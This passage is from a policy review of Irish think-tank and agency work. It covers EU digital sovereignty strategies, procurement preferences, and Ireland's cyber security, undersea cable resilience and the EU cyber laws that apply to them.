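Allen was more encouraged by a declaration that all EU governments signed at the Berlin summit. It described sovereignty as the ability to act independently and called protectionism "neither realistic nor desirable". In October 2026 the Irish government used its International AI Summit to launch a startup incubator, a cabinet subcommittee and a "Dublin Declaration" on safe and sovereign AI (Carolan, 2026, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash*). The signatories, who did not include Italy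 or Spain, promised to "reduce critical dependencies", but Kitson notes that the declaration never defines sovereignty.

Allen proposes an EU strategy that would use clear criteria to identify where sovereignty is really at risk. For each risk, Europe could regulate, diversify its suppliers or invest in an alternative. *A Blueprint for a European Digital Sovereignty Strategy* (Allen, March 2026) develops this proposal and would limit the strategy to cases where Europe's values, democracy or social functioning are "severely and directly at stake". This is a useful filter, but neither piece sets out the criteria, such as how severe a risk must be or who decides.

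#### Public service social media

Social media is Allen's main example of a neglected risk. The technology is fairly simple, but the platforms can influence elections, and some with close ties to foreign governments have faced accusations of doing so deliberately. The US has also pressed the EU to weaken the rules it could use in response.

He suggests that Europe could fund public service social media with the same kind of independence as public broadcasters. In the *Blueprint* he adds safeguards, including legal independence, a plurality of views, and the ability for users to communicate with people on other platforms and take their data elsewhere.

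The biggest obstacle is that people join a social network because their friends are already there. Interoperability would help, but only if the large platforms had to connect to the new service. Allen does not estimate the cost or how many people might use it, though he criticises earlier public spending on search engines that few people wanted. Governments would also need to convince users that a publicly funded network would not favour governments. A small trial would answer some of these questions before the EU spent much money.

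#### Buying European

France and others want public bodies to favour European suppliers. Allen thinks this could lock governments into poor products from companies that know they will get the contract anyway. It could also stop Europe from replacing American suppliers with Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese ones. His alternative, "Open Sovereignty" purchasing, would encourage public bodies to buy critical technology from a wider range of companies and countries.

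The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, argues the opposite. Its *From Compass to Destination*, from January 2025, calls a European preference for critical technologies the "most promising" proposal in the Commission's competitiveness plan. The association wants the EU to reward European innovation and build its own range of technologies, from connectivity to AI, because it believes Europe can no longer rely on foreign services. Its members would gain from a European preference. But public contracts could give young companies the income and reputation they need to compete, and Allen does not say how else they would get them.

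A general preference could also break international trade rules. In *Strategic autonomy in trade*, Jean-Luc Demarty makes this point about the local-content measures the Commission was considering in early 2026. He used to run the Commission's trade department and is open to some trade restrictions, such as excluding China from public contracts.

Allen has the better argument against a broad preference. If the danger is that Washington might cut off a service, a Japanese supplier also reduces that danger, possibly at a lower price. A narrow preference is easier to defend where a failure would be very serious and no other friendly country offers a good alternative.

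#### Sovereignty and growth

Meyers, who is research director at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, starts from a similar definition. For him, digital sovereignty is the EU's ability to regulate digital infrastructure and services in Europe. He compares four ways of protecting it:

1. Build a complete set of European technologies, from networks to AI models.
2. Build European alternatives in a few especially sensitive areas.
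3. Lead in emerging technologies, so that other countries also depend on Europe.
4. Make suppliers reduce the risks, for example by storing data in Europe or preparing a backup service.

Meyers rejects the first as unaffordable. Its supporters estimate the cost at €300 billion, while the Commission's proposed competitiveness fund would provide about €55 billion for digital technology. He recommends combining the other three, and expected the Cloud and AI Development Act, the subject of an IIEA talk, to include some of the fourth. Allen's proposals overlap considerably with Meyers's. Allen also wants other countries to depend on Europe, and gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are vital to chipmaking.

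Meyers also proposes estimating how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, a method missing from Allen's strategy. An American "kill switch" for cloud services may be very unlikely, but it would do so much damage that Europe should still prepare for it.

Allen wants a firm distinction between sovereignty and competitiveness, whereas Meyers argues that falling further behind in innovation would make Europe less sovereign. He therefore wants European companies to make full use of foreign technology, including the best AI models. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, which would benefit from that advice, were among the CERRE members that supported his 2025 paper, but the argument is reasonable on its merits. Allen's distinction is useful for deciding what to protect first, but Meyers is probably right that, over a decade or more, a country with few strong technology companies will have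 little bargaining power.

AI models are difficult for both men's approaches. Allen doubts that Europe needs its own ChatGPT to be sovereign, which was easier to believe when he thought much of AI's promise was hype. As European companies and public services come to rely on much more capable models, losing access would do far more harm. Europe might not need to match the best American models, but under either approach it should at least have a workable substitute ready.

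## Work on cyber security and digital infrastructure

Europe can lose a digital service when somebody hacks a system or cuts a cable, as well as when a foreign supplier withdraws it. The IIEA treats hacking and cable-cutting mainly as defence questions. Its security researchers wrote its two most recent papers on these threats, one with Deloitte and one with Vodafone's support. The researchers worry more about hostile states than the Irish government's cyber agency does.

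### Two programmes, one subject

The IIEA lists talks by the heads of the Irish and British cyber agencies, and a 2026 symposium called *Secure Connections*, on the pages of both its Digital Future Group and its Security and Defence Group. It does not state which group organised them. Neither group lists cyber security among its stated aims. The Security and Defence Group follows EU defence policy, UN peacekeeping and EU–NATO cooperation, according to the IIEA's *Security & Defence* page.

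The papers are easier to classify. Only the security page lists the institute's blog post on cyber policy, its paper on cyber threats to the energy system and its 2025 study with Deloitte. Neither page lists the symposium paper among its publications, but the paper's lead researcher, Cian FitzGerald, specialises in defence and security. The panel *Building Ireland's Cybersecurity Resilience*, which the IIEA organised with the consultancy Accenture, is on neither page.

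### Lessons from the cyber domain

Heinl's blog post, *Developing an effective security strategy in Ireland*, is the earliest of these pieces. She probably wrote it in early 2020, since it describes the state's 2019–2024 cyber strategy as newly published. She argued that physical borders gave Ireland little protection because it was exceptionally well connected to the rest of the world. She also argued that states were combining espionage, hacking and influence campaigns, and that their activity was becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary crime.

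Heinl wanted a national security strategy to guide cyber policy, and closer coordination between the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the new National Security Analysis Centre. She also wanted real partnerships with companies and universities, since state agencies seemed to overlook leading Irish researchers in fields such as AI. She thought the state should publish more about cyber threats, as Britain did, and rely less on foreign intelligence when deciding who was behind an attack.

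The government has since acted on some of this. The NCSC now publishes national risk assessments. In *Speech by Minister Byrne at IIEA Symposium on National Security and Resilience*, Byrne (2025) listed a ministerial council on national security, more resources for the NCSC and a new cyber command in the Defence Forces. A major ransomware attack on the health service in 2021 is more likely to have caused these changes than a blog post.

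Other recommendations have made less progress. Heinl expected the national security strategy to appear soon, but it was still unfinished in early 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *National Security Strategy still unfinished four years after deadline, experts warn*. In 2025 the NCSC was still recommending a research centre to bring government, universities and industry together.

Lindy Cameron, then head of the British NCSC, spoke to the institute online on 25 June 2021, weeks after the attack on the health service. She called the relationship between Ireland and the UK a "source of great strength", according to WiredGov's *Ireland and UK partnership key in countering cyber threats* (2021). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of Cyber Threats to Ireland's Energy, Telecoms and Transport Sectors* also reports her warning of growing threats to cross-border infrastructure, such as the gas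 pipelines and electricity interconnectors that Northern Ireland depends on for its energy.

The institute discussed the energy threat in *Black Swans in the Grey Zone*, a paper on hostile Russian cyber activity. In May 2023 one of its researchers told a parliamentary committee that such attacks can also damage trust in the state, according to the Oireachtas record. This loss of trust may make people more vulnerable to the disinformation that often accompanies an attack.

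### The study with Deloitte

*Secure Together* (FitzGerald and Colfer, 2025) widened the subject from energy to the whole economy. Barry Colfer is the IIEA's director of research. According to RTÉ's *Security gaps putting Irish economy at risk*, the study followed two roundtables and interviews with senior people from government, finance, energy, technology, aviation and academia.

This method is good for finding out what worries the people who run important systems, but it can't measure how often attacks happen. Participants were most concerned about the electricity grid, gas pipelines and undersea cables. They also warned that food would start to disappear from shops within three days of a serious incident at Dublin Port.

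The study warns that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting companies in Ireland". The Irish Examiner's *Food could vanish from shelves within three days* reports that the tech sector cited attempts by Russian, Chinese and Indian services to place operatives in companies. The Irish Times' *‘Considerable’ concern Ireland lacks means to defend itself ahead of EU presidency role* (2025) gives a weaker account of the evidence, in which one tech representative describes having to raise awareness of that risk.

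Three of the study's figures also need care:

- **Almost 90% of Irish companies** have suffered financial loss or disruption from cyberattacks. RTÉ and the Irish Examiner both report this without naming a survey or a period, and roundtables could not have produced it.
- **Three-quarters of undersea cables in the Northern Hemisphere** pass through or near Irish waters, in RTÉ's account. The institute's 2026 paper applies the same share only to transatlantic cables, which is far more plausible.
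- **Over 30% of EU data** is in Ireland. The 2026 paper traces a figure of about 30% to the government's 2019 cyber strategy, so it is seven years old.

FitzGerald and Colfer recommend finishing the national security strategy, strengthening the civil service and telling the public more about the risks, perhaps through a pamphlet to every household. They want to keep this discussion separate from the argument over Irish neutrality, because people often wrongly assume that supporters of more defence spending favour joining NATO.

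Their most practical proposal is a system of security clearances, which would let officials share classified warnings with the companies that run power grids and networks. The NCSC also wants clearances, so that Irish companies and researchers can join classified projects.

The paper also proposes lifting a ban on state enterprise agencies supporting "dual-use" companies, whose technology has civilian and military uses. This could help Irish companies win some of the €800 billion that the EU hopes to unlock for defence. The change is mainly industrial policy, though, and would do less to protect a hospital or a power station.

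Deloitte's exact role in the study is unclear. The two IIEA researchers are the only named authors, and they wrote in the Irish Examiner's *Defence spending* that they had worked "in partnership with Deloitte Ireland". The institute's summary does not mention Deloitte or any payment. Irish Legal News' *Foreign intelligence services ‘actively targeting’ companies in Ireland* reports that Shane Mohan, who leads Deloitte Ireland's work with government, warned when the study came out that businesses might move to safer countries. Deloitte sells advice on security and risk, so it has a commercial interest in that warning.

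### Cables, data centres and who pays

FitzGerald and Colfer's *Secure Connections* (2026) followed two more private roundtables and looked more closely at telecoms. Fourteen undersea cables land in Ireland, and many are about 80% through their expected lives. Data centres used 23% of the country's electricity in 2025.

The war in the Persian Gulf increased concern about data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and millions of people could not pay for a taxi or check their bank balance by phone. Participants thought a similar strike on Ireland was unlikely. Simpler sabotage is easier to imagine, since somebody cut long-distance internet cables in France during the 2024 Olympics.

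The paper's most convincing argument is for spare cable capacity. In 2025 the Irish navy could keep only two ships at sea to watch almost a million square kilometres. New radar and sonar may help identify saboteurs but won't stop them. Extra cables would keep data moving whatever caused the break, including a storm or a careless fishing crew.

Slow permitting is a security problem. Participants praised the new maritime regulator for cutting waiting times from years to months, but court challenges and a shortage of grid connections still delay projects.

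The paper has seven recommendations:

1. Decide how the state and companies should share the cost of resilience, possibly with a tax credit.
2. Give mobile operators longer and more predictable rights to radio spectrum.
3. Speed up security clearances.
4. Hold regular crisis exercises with industry.
5. Give regulators more staff and money.
6. Make national security part of a proposed "public interest test" for court challenges to projects.
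7. Include satellites in emergency planning.

Vodafone supported the paper, according to the IIEA's *Secure Connections* summary. The company would benefit directly from the first two, and its Irish chief executive wrote a foreword. FitzGerald and Colfer do not estimate the cost of a tax credit or ask how much companies would spend without one. They report some disagreement, including an official's warning against a "big blunderbuss of deregulation" and an industry participant's view that there was "a little bit of catastrophising" in the wider debate.

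Feargal Ó Coigligh, the top civil servant in the communications department, gave the keynote at the symposium that launched the paper. The panel included a Vodafone executive and the chairperson of ComReg, which regulates Vodafone. The IIEA's *Ireland’s Digital Infrastructure and the Security of European Connectivity* page lists the speakers but does not summarise what they said.

### Criminals or hostile states?

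NCSC director Richard Browne also spoke at the institute, probably in 2025. The summary in the IIEA's *Ireland's Cybersecurity Challenges* lists his topics, including the next national cyber strategy, but not his conclusions. The NCSC's *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment*, which has a foreword by Browne, is a better guide to the agency's thinking.

The NCSC ranks cybercrime as the main cyber threat to Irish people, businesses and infrastructure. It considers hostile states a significant threat, but rates the likelihood of a successful direct attack on Irish critical infrastructure as "relatively low". FitzGerald and Colfer emphasise sabotage and spying much more, and their greatest concern in *Secure Together* was an armed attack on an EU country. This is partly because they cover physical attacks as well as hacking.

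Ireland can also suffer from an attack aimed at somebody else. In November 2023 hackers linked to a state broke into Israeli-made control devices in several countries, probably without caring where the devices were. One device ran a private water scheme in the west of Ireland, and up to 160 households lost water for as long as two days. In 2017 hackers targeted Irish energy companies through their less secure suppliers, but failed.

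The NCSC also rates each critical sector by the likelihood and impact of a successful attack in a "reasonable worst-case" scenario. It puts the likelihood at 76–90% for public administration, 56–75% for digital infrastructure and near the top of the 36–55% band for energy, where the damage would be severe. These ratings cover criminals and indirect attacks as well as states, so they do not necessarily contradict "relatively low". The NCSC does not define the period these percentages cover, so they are more useful for comparing sectors than for predicting attacks.

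Accidents can also disrupt digital infrastructure, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. The NCSC cites the crash to argue for a wider choice of suppliers, much as FitzGerald and Colfer argue for more cables.

Parts of the assessment are already dated. The NCSC thought AI might significantly affect the vulnerability of critical systems by 2027. In November 2026 its British counterpart reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The British agency also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, which supports the NCSC's focus on basic defences. *Secure Connections* discusses AI mainly as a source of demand for data centres, chips and fibre.

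### EU cyber law

Three EU laws set most of the rules in this area:

| Law | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makes manufacturers build security into hardware and software, and maintain it after sale | In force since December 2024; reporting of exploited flaws since September 2026; most duties from December 2027 |
| Cyber Solidarity Act | Creates a network of centres to detect threats, emergency help between countries and reviews of major incidents | In force since February 2025 |
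| NIS2 Directive | Makes organisations in critical sectors manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and give a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | Countries had until October 2024 to write it into national law |

The IIEA overview of EU digital policy explains the first two. It mentions NIS2 only in connection with the Digital Omnibus, which would reduce overlapping incident reports.

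The laws cover different parts of the same problem. If a hospital buys an internet-connected camera with a security flaw, the Cyber Resilience Act makes the manufacturer responsible for fixing it. NIS2 makes the hospital responsible for protecting its network in case attackers exploit the flaw. The Cyber Solidarity Act mostly sets up help between governments, so it places few duties on the manufacturer or the hospital.

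NIS2 allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Ireland missed the deadline for adopting it. When the NCSC published its 2025 assessment, the justice minister was still bringing forward the National Cyber Security Bill, which would also give the NCSC a legal basis.

The NCSC wants Ireland to implement the EU rules in full, and Browne calls for "an aggressive response by the State". FitzGerald and Colfer are more doubtful, arguing that the combined burden of the rules may leave companies with less money for spare capacity. Officials and companies at their roundtables complained of overlapping rules. The two positions are partly compatible, because governments could remove duplicate reporting requirements without lowering security standards.

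The evidence on cost is weaker. The Commission estimates that removing high-risk Chinese equipment from Europe's mobile networks, under a proposed update to the Cybersecurity Act, would cost €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years. FitzGerald and Colfer suggest that this may be too low, because the business lobby Ibec estimates a cost of nearly €730 million for Irish industry alone. But Ibec's figure covers industry in general, not only mobile networks, which may explain the gap.
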